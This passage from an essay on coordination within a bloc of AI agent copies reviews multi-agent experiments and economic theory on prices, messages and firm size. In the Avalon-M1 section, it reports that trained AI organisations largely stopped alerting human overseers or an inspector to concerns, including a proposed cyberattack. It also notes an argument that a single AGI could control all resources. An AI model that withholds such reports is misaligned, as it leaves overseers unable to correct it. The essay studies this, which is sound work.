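HiddenBench makes pooling knowledge easy in one respect, because each agent has so few private facts that four agents can tell each other everything in four short messages. Sharing everything would be tedious for forty bakeries and unworkable for the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform. With that many agents, each one has to judge which facts are worth sending.

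### Long documents and short messages

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, tested that judgement on more realistic work. They drew problems from 12 collections of contracts, regulations, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they found a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer, so that removing any one of them leaves it open. They then gave each problem to eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from the Gemma and Qwen families, in three forms:

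- One agent gets all the necessary facts.
- Each member of a team gets one of the facts, and a coordinator questions the members one at a time and then decides.
- The members get the long documents that contain the facts, and have to find them.

On average, dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find the facts in the documents lowered it by another 19.9. The first loss comes from communication and the second from agents overlooking facts, which they then cannot pass on.

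Part of the communication loss came from the coordinator's questions. With two Qwen3 models on 59 finance problems, letting everyone speak in turn beat using a coordinator by 17.8 points when each member held one fact. When one member held all the facts but one, the lead grew to 31.4 points. That member nearly always got to speak, but it answered the coordinator's narrow question and left out other facts the team needed. When Park and colleagues replayed these discussions with the coordinator's question replaced by "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinator's extra disadvantage in this case disappeared.

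A different difficulty arose on 44 tax problems, where some members held no useful fact. The team succeeded 69.7% of the time when those members had nothing to read, but 22.5% of the time when they had documents, although the members with the useful facts knew the same things in both cases. Park and colleagues then deleted the messages from the members without useful facts and had the model decide again, which raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%.

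Team theory assumes that a team can ignore messages that don't help, but these agents could not do so reliably. In a bloc of such agents, irrelevant reports would worsen the decision-maker's choices as well as take computing to read. This is a stronger reason to limit messages than those in the theory, but it should weaken as models get better at ignoring irrelevant information.

Agents also do worse when their messages must be very short. With GPT-5.5 on two sets of legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens (roughly 25 words) to 128 (roughly 100 words) increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

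Park and colleagues also trained a small, old model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward that depended only on the team's final answer. In one experiment, team members passed the turn to one another, and each learned when to speak and whom to pass to. Scores on one set of financial problems rose from 21.9% to 41.1%. On another set, which the model had practised only in teams of two or three, the scores of teams of four rose from 33.5% to 41.1%. The share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62% to 87% on the validation problems, though the model was not rewarded for speaking. When the trained model held the discussions and the untrained model made the final decisions, scores improved about as much as when the trained model did both, so the training had mostly improved the discussions.

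So part of the failure to share comes from what models have learned to do, and training as a team can change it. But better teamwork doesn't always produce better answers. In a second experiment, a coordinator trained on contracts learned to question every member and still did so on merger agreements, where its score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

### What the extra messages cost

Li, Park and their colleagues designed tasks that one uninformed agent cannot solve. Often, however, one agent could do the whole job, and the question is whether a team would do it better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, later revised and enlarged), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared one agent with four kinds of team that had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini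 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two of the teams had an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Extra work from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the separate outputs | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Everyone with everyone, in rounds of debate | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
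| Centralised | Each agent with the orchestrator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some messages between agents | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The decentralised team took 263% more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent, the centralised team 285% more, and the hybrid team 515% more. On average, the teams solved about as many tasks as the single agent. All the agents were working on the same task, so none of the overhead came from bargaining or distrust. This is the most direct evidence so far that coordination overhead remains substantial even when agents share a goal. Kim and colleagues didn't test teams of agents with different owners, so their results don't show how much larger the overhead would be for such teams.

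The last column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much additional work their mistakes cause. The figure for independent agents is 17.2 times that for a single agent, but this does not mean that they fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at 1.1 to 1.3 when they measured it by failed tasks. The averages in the table imply the same, since independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. Once the researchers had allowed for other measures of coordination, differences in the estimated extra work did not help to predict success. The finding that independent agents, which could not see one another's mistakes, did worst overall does seem solid.

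The averages also conceal very large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computer work | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
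| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. On Finance Agent, a centralised team solved 63% of the tasks and a single agent solved 35%. One member could study the regulators, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. The team gave each of these steps to a different agent, although any one of them could have done all three.

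PlanCraft involved hardly any dispersed knowledge at first, but splitting the work among the agents created some. The token budget was fixed, so the tokens the team used to share that knowledge were no longer available for thinking. The failures came from neither missing knowledge nor conflicting aims.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Today's models pass that threshold on more tasks than the models in the study did, so on the same tasks a team with an equal budget should now help less often. The original finding held up in most of their statistical checks, but the exact threshold is less certain. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

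The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to a few averages and found that turns rise roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, which they project to about 157 turns for a team of ten. The number of pairs of agents, which Dai's argument does not reduce, grows almost as the square of team size. With so few data points, the curve is a poor guide to large teams, but it does not support the idea that copies avoid the rise in coordination work as headcount grows.

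### Copies trained on one reward

All of Kim and colleagues' models had learned to work mostly alone. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model from the start to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, choosing their roles and tools. The copies share a message board with channels, an archive and a workspace, and each can read a full record of what any other has done. All the copies have the same weights, and training reinforces every copy's output according to how well the organisation has done, without trying to work out who contributed what. This system is the closest in these experiments to the bloc that Dai and Bostrom had in mind, though it is small and its model is well behind the best available.

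With eight hires, the organisation did better than a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. But it used far more computing, so Zarov and colleagues added two fairer comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents each tried the task without communicating, and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

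| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Finding facts by search (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Where the organisation beat a single copy, extra thinking alone recovered about four fifths of the gain. Over the 14 benchmarks with all the comparisons, the organisation scored less than a point higher than the eight separate agents. It did best on jobs that had to be divided up and put back together. Separate attempts did best where at least one of the eight was likely to succeed and the selector could recognise the success. A bloc could use either method, depending on the job, and separate attempts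 require hardly any communication.

The clearest gain was in speed. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed to write as many tokens, and in a little over half the time of the eight separate attempts. A proof took the organisation 48 minutes, compared with 132 for the single agent. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second, so the times don't include delays from busy servers.

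In training, each run had a deadline, which rose over time from two hours to just over five, and the organisation kept whatever reward it had earned by then. Without a deadline, the reward would not have favoured working in parallel. In a separate test on research questions, a single agent and an organisation each had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to search, then unlimited time to write. The organisation did worse than the single agent only at three minutes, much of which it spent planning and hiring. On engineering problems that lasted up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes but finished only about one point ahead. The organisation with eight hires finished slightly behind.

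Two other models of similar or larger size each did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, started from the same base model as Avalon. Zarov and colleagues caution that this may just be because the models were unfamiliar with the message board and hiring tools. Still, the result fits with what Park and colleagues found in training, that giving identical copies a common task does not make them a good team.

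### How the trained teams divided software projects

The organisation's training tasks included building 15 kinds of software from scratch, such as a chess engine and a football management game. Early in training, the chief executive usually split the program into components and gave one to each specialist, who reported back directly. Such plans fell from 71% to 36% of the total, while plans that gave the code to one agent and hired others to test and review it rose from 22% to 49%. Lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%.

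On the chess engine, for example, the lead engineer wrote most of the program, then reported to the chief executive that it passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests and sorted the failures by cause. One specialist was already working on castling in a variant of chess, another on finding checkmates, and a third on speed. Each had a separate problem in a program that someone else had already made coherent.

The lead became the centre of communication without becoming a manager in the usual sense. Other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read one another's, and the chief executive read it 25 times as often as anyone else's. But the lead spent only 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and it did twice as much of the building as they did. In Radner's model of a hierarchy, managers mostly add up and pass on what others report, whereas here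 the agent at the centre did most of the work. Zarov and colleagues compare the arrangement to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's writing on software, where one programmer does the main work and everyone else assists.

A likely reason is that the parts of a program depend closely on one another. When several agents write the parts, each makes decisions that the others need to know about, and any decision an agent fails to share can cause a conflict in the code. A single builder makes all those decisions itself, and the other agents can read the result. This avoids some of the difficulty of sharing knowledge by keeping it in one place, but less of the work happens in parallel.

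In the longer projects, output grew more slowly than the number of specialists. Lines of code grew as about the 0.41 power of that number, so eight specialists wrote some 2.3 times as much as one. Eight wrote about four times as much as one on open-ended tasks, which allow many approaches, and about twice as much on tasks with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a crude measure, and the calculation leaves out the chief executive's work, an omission that probably makes the growth look slower than it was.

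Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. This growth fits a hierarchy, in which messages pass through a few hubs, much better than a network in which everybody talks to everybody. The large teams with the best results spent only 15–20% of their time on coordination, so many of the others were coordinating too much. Training also penalised the chief executive for hiring fewer agents than it was allowed, so the size of these teams is weak evidence of how many agents the work needed. Nine agents is also very few compared with the roughly 10,000 that, according to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran at once in the group that finished its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

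### When copies have separate payoffs

As training went on, the share of runs in which one of Avalon's specialists planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Zarov and colleagues then put copies of the model into situations where each copy had something of its own to gain or lose.

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. At one stage of training, copies of one model contributed 81% of their money. Fifty steps later they contributed 31%, and by the end they had recovered to only about half. When the copies could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. So the copies needed the kind of enforcement that Dai expected a shared goal to make unnecessary.

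In a stag hunt, a player can take a small, certain reward or join a hunt that gives a larger one if enough others also join. Here at least six of the eight copies had to join. The share that joined fell from 98% to 56% over training. The copies said increasingly often that they could not be sure what the others would do, although the others were copies of themselves. Their reasoning did not become more selfish. In a third scenario, a trapped crew needed two members to leave so that the air would last. In 2 of the last 30 runs, the crew drew lots, most of those drawn declined to go, and everyone still aboard ran out of air.

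The games gave each of these agents its own payoff, so they were not a bloc with one goal. The results matter because identical weights do not give copies a common goal if their instructions give them separate interests. A bloc that rewarded its units separately might bring back some of the incentive problems.

A bloc that obeys an owner must also keep the owner informed, and the trained organisations got worse at this. In one scenario, the agents could override a committee of humans but never did. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but after step 100 at most 7% of runs included such a report. In a second scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They kept refusing, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. In a third, about an unsafe product, reporting dropped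 and later mostly recovered.

The agents usually recognised the problem and had a way to report it. Training rewarded them only for how well the organisation did its task. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined for this reason, though they did not test it. The owner may also have wanted to be told about trouble, but that was not part of the goal the copies learned to share.

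## Prices as messages inside the bloc

In the experiments on pooling knowledge, agents had to put what they knew into sentences, and they often left out the part that mattered. Agents that only have to divide something scarce can use much shorter messages. A price and a few replies are often enough, even if nobody owns the scarce thing or pays for it.

### Dividing computing power

Suppose that a bloc has 100 processors and two units that want to use them, one planning deliveries and the other forecasting sales. With x processors, the delivery unit adds 20√x to the shared goal and the forecasting unit adds 40√x, so for both of them each extra processor adds less than the one before. Each unit knows only its own curve, and the centre knows neither. The centre could proceed as follows:

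1. It announces a price of 2 per processor. Each unit works out how many processors it would use if every one of them took 2 away from the shared goal. One more processor adds 10/√x in the delivery unit, which falls to 2 at 25 processors, and 20/√x in the forecasting unit, which falls to 2 at 100. Together they ask for 125.
2. The centre doesn't have that many, so it raises the price to 2.5. The units now ask for 16 and 64, or 80 in all.
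3. That would leave 20 processors idle, so the centre tries prices in between. At about 2.24 the units ask for 20 and 80, which uses all 100.

This split adds about 447 to the shared goal, compared with 424 for an equal split and 400 for giving everything to the forecasting unit. The centre found the best split without seeing either curve.

The procedure is a small version of Lange's planning board, except that nobody pays the prices. If the units had separate owners, such prices would be useless, because each unit would ask for as many processors as it could use. A copy that shares the bloc's goal limits its request because it can tell from the price what a processor would be worth elsewhere.

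At the final split, one more processor would add about 2.24 to the goal in either unit. This is the processor's shadow price. With 50 processors each, the last one adds 1.41 in the delivery unit and 2.83 in the forecasting unit, so moving a processor from delivery to forecasting would gain about 1.4. Such gains are possible until the two figures are equal. The bloc can also use the shadow price when dealing with outsiders. It should rent another processor if the rent would take less than 2.24 from the goal.

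Arrow and Hurwicz (1951), in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, gave a general form of this kind of adjustment. Users move their quantities in whichever direction raises the value minus the price, and the price of a resource rises while they want more than there is and falls while they want less. Whether the price settles depends on the size of the steps, and a centre that doesn't know the curves doesn't know the right size. If the centre starts at 2 and adds 0.01 for every processor requested beyond 100, three adjustments bring the price to 2.236, which is almost exactly right. If it adds 0.03 instead, the price never settles and keeps swinging between about 1.7 and 4.1.

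### When the centre has to send more than a price

*Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) sets out a procedure for solving linear programmes. The central kitchen used a linear programme to get its plan of 40 trays of rolls and 20 of cakes from 100 kilos of flour and 80 hours of oven time. Suppose now that one unit bakes the rolls and can make at most 50 trays, and another bakes the cakes and can make at most 40.

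1. The centre starts with prices of zero, and each unit proposes its best plan. The roll unit proposes 50 trays, which would use 100 kilos and 50 hours and earn 250. The cake unit proposes 40 trays, which would use 40 kilos and 80 hours and earn 160.
2. The two plans together need too much of both resources, so the centre looks for the best mix of the proposals it has received. The answer is 80% of the roll plan and 50% of the cake plan, which earns 280.
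3. The same small calculation gives shadow prices of 2 for a kilo of flour and 1 for an hour of oven time. The centre announces them and asks for better proposals. Neither unit has one, so the procedure stops.

In a larger problem, each unit would have many limits of its own that it never needs to report to the centre. The process would take more rounds, but always a finite number.

The final prices alone could not have produced this plan. A tray of rolls earns 5 and uses flour and oven time worth 5, and a tray of cakes earns 4 and uses 4 worth. A unit that knew only the prices would have no reason to prefer 40 trays to none, so the centre must also send the 80% and the 50%. According to *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models*, prices alone are generally not enough in linear models, though sending the units a ranking along with the prices often makes the percentages unnecessary.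 *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no set of prices would lead a company's divisions, each deciding independently, to the best plan for the company. A price was enough in the processor example because the curves bend, so each unit has exactly one best answer to any price.

### Stopping after one exchange

A bloc can't always wait for prices to settle. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) worked out what a team can achieve with a single exchange of messages. They suggest thinking of the managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximise total output, with no aims of their own. Each enterprise manager knows two facts about local production and chooses a technique. A resource manager divides a scarce resource among the enterprises, and only it knows the supply. It announces a price, which is useful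 only because it reveals the supply, and each enterprise manager replies with the amount it would use.

Output would be no higher if each enterprise manager sent both facts instead of that one number, because the amount demanded already combines them in the way that matters for dividing the resource. Output would be higher if everyone knew everything, because each manager could then fit the technique to the enterprise's exact share. But the loss from lacking full information never exceeds a fixed limit, however many enterprises there are, while the gain from communicating grows at least in proportion to their number. In a large team, one exchange is therefore almost as good as full information. This result depends on quadratic output curves and on local conditions that vary independently. Groves and Radner also found that the best rules for the managers do not maximise profit at any common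 price. So a manager who shares the goal should use the price as information rather than simply maximise profit as a firm would.

*Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand* (Hart and Groves, 1982) models firms that each calculate what they need from local information only. Each firm receives exactly that amount until the resource runs out, and the remaining firms get nothing. If the firms calculate their demands the right way, output per firm approaches the full-information maximum as the number of firms grows. Presumably local surprises cancel out, so total demand is almost predictable. A bloc might therefore need hardly any messages to allocate a resource when thousands of copies each need a little of it.

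### Whether the bloc has to use prices

Arrow, in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, points out that decentralisation makes sense only if sending information takes resources, since otherwise everyone could send everything to one place. In the processor example, each unit could easily have done so if the centre knew that both curves were multiples of √x, because it would only have had to send its multiple, 20 or 40. Most of what units know can't be reduced to such a simple formula.

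The centre could also have announced quantities and asked for values. Given 50 processors each, the units would report that the last processor adds 1.41 and 2.83. The centre would then move processors to the forecasting unit until both units reported 2.24, with the split at 20 and 80. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman saw no difference in principle in the information the two methods require. Both methods also produce a price, which here is the 2.24 that both units report.

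In the 1960s and 1970s economists began to prove theorems about how few numbers coordination requires. They imagined somebody who announces a proposed allocation and prices, which each agent checks using only what it knows itself. If all of them accept, the allocation must be efficient, in the sense that no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Leonid Hurwicz, and then Mount and Reiter in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974), showed that no announcement can do this with fewer numbers than the prices and trades of a competitive market. With K agents and L goods, the market needs K(L − 1) numbers. Forty branches trading ten goods would need 360 numbers, made up of 9 relative prices and 351 quantities.

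Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that the competitive market is the only process that reaches an efficient allocation with the minimum number of message variables. The theorem requires that nobody ends up worse off than with the goods they started with. Owners who can refuse to trade would insist on this, but copies own nothing, and a bloc may take everything from one branch if another has a better use for it, so the theorem doesn't apply to a bloc. The minimum doesn't depend on this condition.

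A bloc wants the allocation with the highest total, which is more than efficiency in this sense. Jordan shows that a planner who maximises one particular total needs KL numbers, which would be 400 for the forty branches. The processor example fits this count. It has two agents and one good, and it needs two numbers, the price and one unit's share, which together determine the other unit's share.

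These theorems have restrictive assumptions:

- People can divide the goods as finely as they like.
- A mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, which rules out fixed costs.
- Small changes in circumstances allow small changes in the message. Without some such rule, agents could cheat by interleaving digits, for example by packing 0.12 and 0.34 into the single number 0.1324.
- Only the size of the final announcement counts. The rounds of messages that lead up to it are free, and so is all computing.

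Walker found in *On the informational size of message spaces* that whether Mount and Reiter's result holds depends on how informational efficiency is defined. It holds under the definition he considered best.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, dropped the first three assumptions and proved that any procedure that always finds the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it. Suppose a repair crew can visit only one branch today. If the station branch reports that a visit is worth at least 7 and the seaside branch that it is worth at most 6, the centre knows where to send the crew. It also knows that at any price between 6 and 7, only the station branch would ask for the crew. If the reports were instead "at least 5" and "at most 6", the centre couldn't be sure where the crew should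 go, and no price would be sure to separate the branches. The proof extends this to any number of agents and options. The price of an option for an agent is the most the agent could still gain from it, compared with the proposed allocation, given everything the agent has reported so far.

Nisan and Segal assume that every agent reports truthfully. Like the earlier theorems, theirs counts only communication and ignores incentives to lie, so it holds for copies with a shared goal as well as for separate owners. It doesn't require anyone to announce a price or to buy or sell anything. The prices may differ for every agent and every package of goods. A bloc that sent every report to the centre would also satisfy the theorem, because the centre could work out the prices from the reports.

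The same paper gives a limit on how much communication a shared goal can save. Separate owners need a reason to be honest. One way is to pay each owner the total value that the others receive, so that each owner's payoff equals the total for the whole group. To recover the money, the organiser can charge each owner the total value the others could have achieved without that owner. Working out these charges can mean solving the problem again without each owner in turn. This multiplies the communication by at most N + 1 for N owners, or 41 for forty branches, and often by much less. Members of a bloc already share one payoff, so the bloc can skip these payments and charges.

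### Fixed costs and packages

The processor example works because every extra processor is worth a little less than the one before. Suppose instead that the delivery unit needs 60 processors to run its model at all and gains 300 from running it. The forecasting unit also needs 60 and gains 290. An accounts unit can use up to 40 processors and gains 2 from each. The best plan gives 60 to deliveries and 40 to accounts, for a total gain of 380. But no single price per processor can produce this plan, because the forecasting unit will ask for processors unless the price is above 4.83, and the accounts unit will ask only if the price is 2 or less.

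Prices for packages would work, for example 295 for a block of 60 processors and 80 for a block of 40. But when the items differ and the value of each depends on which others come with it, the number of possible packages doubles with every item, so thirty items make more than a billion packages. Nisan and Segal proved that if the agents' values can take any form, always finding the best allocation requires sending at least one number for every package.

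Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much in the worst case. With two agents, giving all the items to whichever values the full set more always achieves at least half the maximum value. Nisan and Segal calculated that, with 40 items, any procedure that guarantees more than half needs at least 138 billion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second would need 14 seconds to send them, but it would need three and a half hours for 50 items, 137 days for 60 and about 355 years for 70. If the link were a thousand times faster, the bloc could handle about ten more items in the same time.

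These are worst cases, and many real problems are easier:

- If the items are identical, as processors are, a bloc can get within any chosen percentage of the best result with a number of bits that grows only like the logarithm of the number of items, even with fixed costs. In the example with blocks of 60, each unit could simply report the points at which its gain jumps.
- If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes an agent want less of another, one price per item is enough.
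- If each further item adds less the more an agent already has, the centre can go through the items one by one and give each to the agent that gains most from it. This takes one number per agent per item and always achieves at least half the maximum.

For other cases with fixed costs, *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process* (Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, 1975) proposes a process with random steps that is meant to find the best allocation where market prices fail.

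Prices therefore work best in a bloc for interchangeable goods that every unit wants, such as processors, electricity and flour. They work poorly for a software project, because the value of one component depends on how the others work. For such projects, the Avalon organisations assigned most of the code to one builder.

### Weitzman's formula

Sometimes a bloc has time for only one message before the work starts. Weitzman compared sending a price with sending a quantity when the centre doesn't know exactly what production will cost.

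Suppose a kitchen needs about 100 trays of dough a day from a bakehouse. The hundredth tray costs 12 on bad days and 8 on good days, and only the bakehouse knows which kind of day it is. Each tray costs 0.2 more than the one before. If the kitchen orders 100 trays, it gets 100. If it announces a price of 10, it gets 90 trays on bad days and 110 on good ones.

Which is better depends on how quickly extra trays lose their value. If each further tray is worth 0.05 less than the one before, the best number on a bad day is 92. The price comes close to that and does better than the fixed order by 7.5 a day. If each further tray is worth 0.4 less, because the shops need almost exactly 100, the best number is about 97, and the fixed order does better by 10. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price is

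σ²(c − b)/(2c²),

where σ² is the variance in the cost of the last tray (4 in this example), c is how fast that cost rises with each tray, and b is how fast the value of a tray falls. In words, a price is better when the cost of one more tray changes faster than its value, and an order is better when the value changes faster. The advantage in either direction grows with the centre's uncertainty about costs. Uncertainty about the value of the trays makes no difference as long as it is unrelated to the costs.

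An order is much safer when costs hardly rise with output. If each extra tray cost only 0.02 more than the last, the bakehouse would respond to the price of 10 by baking no trays on bad days and 200 on good ones. Weitzman thought that orders also suit work that needs close coordination, such as making a special kind of ball bearing for a factory's own machines. A shortage of bearings delays everything that needs them, while any extra ones sit in a warehouse.

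Prices do better relative to orders when there are many producers, because a price shifts work from producers whose costs turn out high to those whose costs turn out low, and the variations in their costs partly cancel out. In the example where the shops need almost exactly 100 trays, prices and orders would do equally well if two smaller bakehouses with unrelated costs shared the work, and the price would be better by 8 a day if ten did. The advantage of having many producers disappears if all their costs rise and fall together, which is more likely when copies of one system do the work and run into the same difficulties at the same time.

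Weitzman assumed that the centre could send only a single price or a single quantity, because longer instructions take a lot of work to draw up and are hard to understand, and because producers may misreport their costs. Neither reason is strong in a bloc of AI agents. The kitchen could send the bakehouse a complete schedule of what each additional tray is worth, and the bakehouse could choose 97 trays on bad days and 103 on good ones. A schedule wouldn't be enough for ten bakehouses, because the value of one bakehouse's trays depends on how many the others make. They would need at least one more exchange of messages, and Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities would matter only when there was no time for that exchange.

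## Whether an organisation can copy the market and intervene only where it helps

A bloc could combine prices and orders by running each unit as if it were a separate firm, with its own accounts, suppliers and customers, and giving orders only in the few cases where they would help. If that works, the bloc can never do worse than the separate firms it imitates, however badly it plans.

### The argument

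1. A bloc can tell its units to do whatever separate firms in their position would do, and the results will be the same.
2. The centre can override a unit wherever the shared goal would gain, and leave everything else as it was.
3. So the bloc does as well as separate firms in most cases and better in the rest.

Selective intervention means leaving units to act as independent firms would and overriding them only where this yields a net gain. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the American economist Oliver Williamson (1985) posed the puzzle of why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. He quotes Tracy Lewis's argument that a dominant firm can at least use a new input exactly as a small rival would have. Since firms don't keep merging until only one is left, the argument must fail somewhere, at least for firms staffed by people.

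Several explanations of why firms stop growing fail to solve this puzzle. In 1967 Williamson himself had blamed the distortion of messages as they pass up and down a hierarchy. He drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's version. The last copy was recognisably a cat. But distortion limits only a firm that sends its decisions to the top. A firm that leaves most decisions where they were before a merger has hardly any more messages to distort. Williamson makes the same objection to a model that blames delay, and it would also apply to the limits that Van Zandt and Radner found for large hierarchies.

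Robin Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* compares a dozen separate public companies with a dozen divisions of one company. The divisions have the same accounts and performance pay for managers as the companies, and investors can buy tracking stocks, which are shares tied to a single division. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone. Perhaps large firms don't work this way because they can't, as divisions may be unable to reproduce the accounts, investors and incentives of separate firms. Or perhaps chief executives won't hold back, because a boss with little to do would find it hard to justify being paid more than the division managers. Hanson found the second explanation more plausible.

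An AI agent at the centre of a bloc would have no salary or status to protect, so the objection that the centre won't limit itself to helpful interventions is much weaker for a bloc. In the exchange with Shah, Dai used Hanson's model to argue that knowledge costs would not stop a single AGI controlling all resources from being the most efficient arrangement. If planning from the centre took too many resources, the AGI could run its divisions like companies.

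Even if a bloc can copy the market and intervene only where it helps, it does at least as well as the market only by the standard of its own goal. A market serves many people's goals at once, while a bloc that copied it perfectly would still use the proceeds for its own goal.

### Why firms staffed by people can't do it

Williamson imagined a manufacturer that buys one of its suppliers. The supplier's former owner stays on as manager and keeps whatever profit the division makes, but agrees to accept any change the manufacturer asks for. In principle, this keeps an owner's effort and ends the haggling, but the manager no longer owns the machines, so he runs them too hard and skips maintenance. The manufacturer controls the accounts, so it can lower the price it pays the division or charge it extra costs. If the division develops a better process, the manufacturer's staff will claim part of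 the credit, and the manager will try less hard next time. Firms therefore tend to pay division managers salaries, which reduces these abuses but also some of the managers' effort.

Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, finds that all the explanations he reviews share one idea, that the owner is still there after the contract is signed and can't commit to staying out. Even a kind owner has this problem. In a model that Crémer published in 1995, an owner may see directly that a worker is able, and will then keep him even after a bad result. The worker knows this and makes less effort than he would for a distant customer who could judge him only by results.

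A bloc's centre would also know a great deal about its units and could intervene at any time. But in each of these explanations, the harm happens because somebody makes less effort, hides something or takes something when the owner might step in. A copy that wants the result for its own sake will make the effort whether or not it expects to be forgiven. So these explanations give no reason to expect selective intervention to fail inside a bloc.

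They may still matter when the bloc deals with outsiders. Crémer also describes how the public can be worse off when a state-owned firm competes with private ones than if all the firms were private. The state firm aims at the public good, but it can't commit in advance to how much it will produce. Similarly, a small independent bakery can truthfully tell a flour merchant that a higher price would ruin it, but a bakery in the bloc can't, because the merchant knows that the centre could cover the difference.

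Crémer also mentions a reverse puzzle, that merging should never be necessary because two independent firms could sign a contract to act as if they had merged. By this reasoning, separate owners could imitate a bloc wherever acting as one works better. But nobody can write a contract that covers everything, and each owner would exploit the gaps. Copies with a shared goal would not want to exploit them, so it should be easier for a bloc to imitate separate owners than the reverse.

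Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, lists three rival explanations of the limits of firms. Williamson's is that managers can't promise to leave their subordinates alone. Arrow's concerns how information is organised inside firms. Mises's, which Klein prefers, is that a firm can't calculate without market prices. A shared goal removes only the problem Williamson describes.

### What stakes do besides motivate

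The first premise is that units told to act like separate firms will get the same results. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, gives a reason to doubt it. Hayek argued that competition makes sense only where nobody knows the outcome in advance, as with a race or an examination, and that it would be wasteful if somebody already knew everything that economics textbooks treat as given. He also claimed that an organisation can use only the knowledge of the people who run it, whereas a market uses everyone's. This is a fair objection to an organisation that makes every decision at the top, but not to one that leaves decisions to the copy on the spot. His stronger point is that people can discover some facts only by trying things that may fail.

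When a bakery owner puts her savings into a new kind of oven, she has a reason to think carefully, because she will lose money if she is wrong. Her stake also limits how long she can go on being wrong. If customers don't buy enough of her bread, she loses the money and can no longer decide what to try next, while owners who guessed better have more to invest. A shared goal can also give AI agents a reason to think carefully, but it doesn't limit how long they can go on being wrong, because an agent that sincerely wants cheaper bread can still be wrong about how to bake it. Minton's claim that economic knowledge comes from trading with something at stake doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

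Laboratory markets suggest that traders' motives matter less than one might think. *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’* (Smith, 2015) connects such experiments, which Smith has run since the 1960s, to Hayek's ideas about competition. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders with programs that made random offers and were barred only from trading at a loss. The programs weren't trying to achieve anything, yet they captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, much as people did. But the experimenters had decided beforehand what each item was worth to each trader. Hayek had said in 1968 that such an experiment would be of little interest, because it leaves competition nothing to discover.

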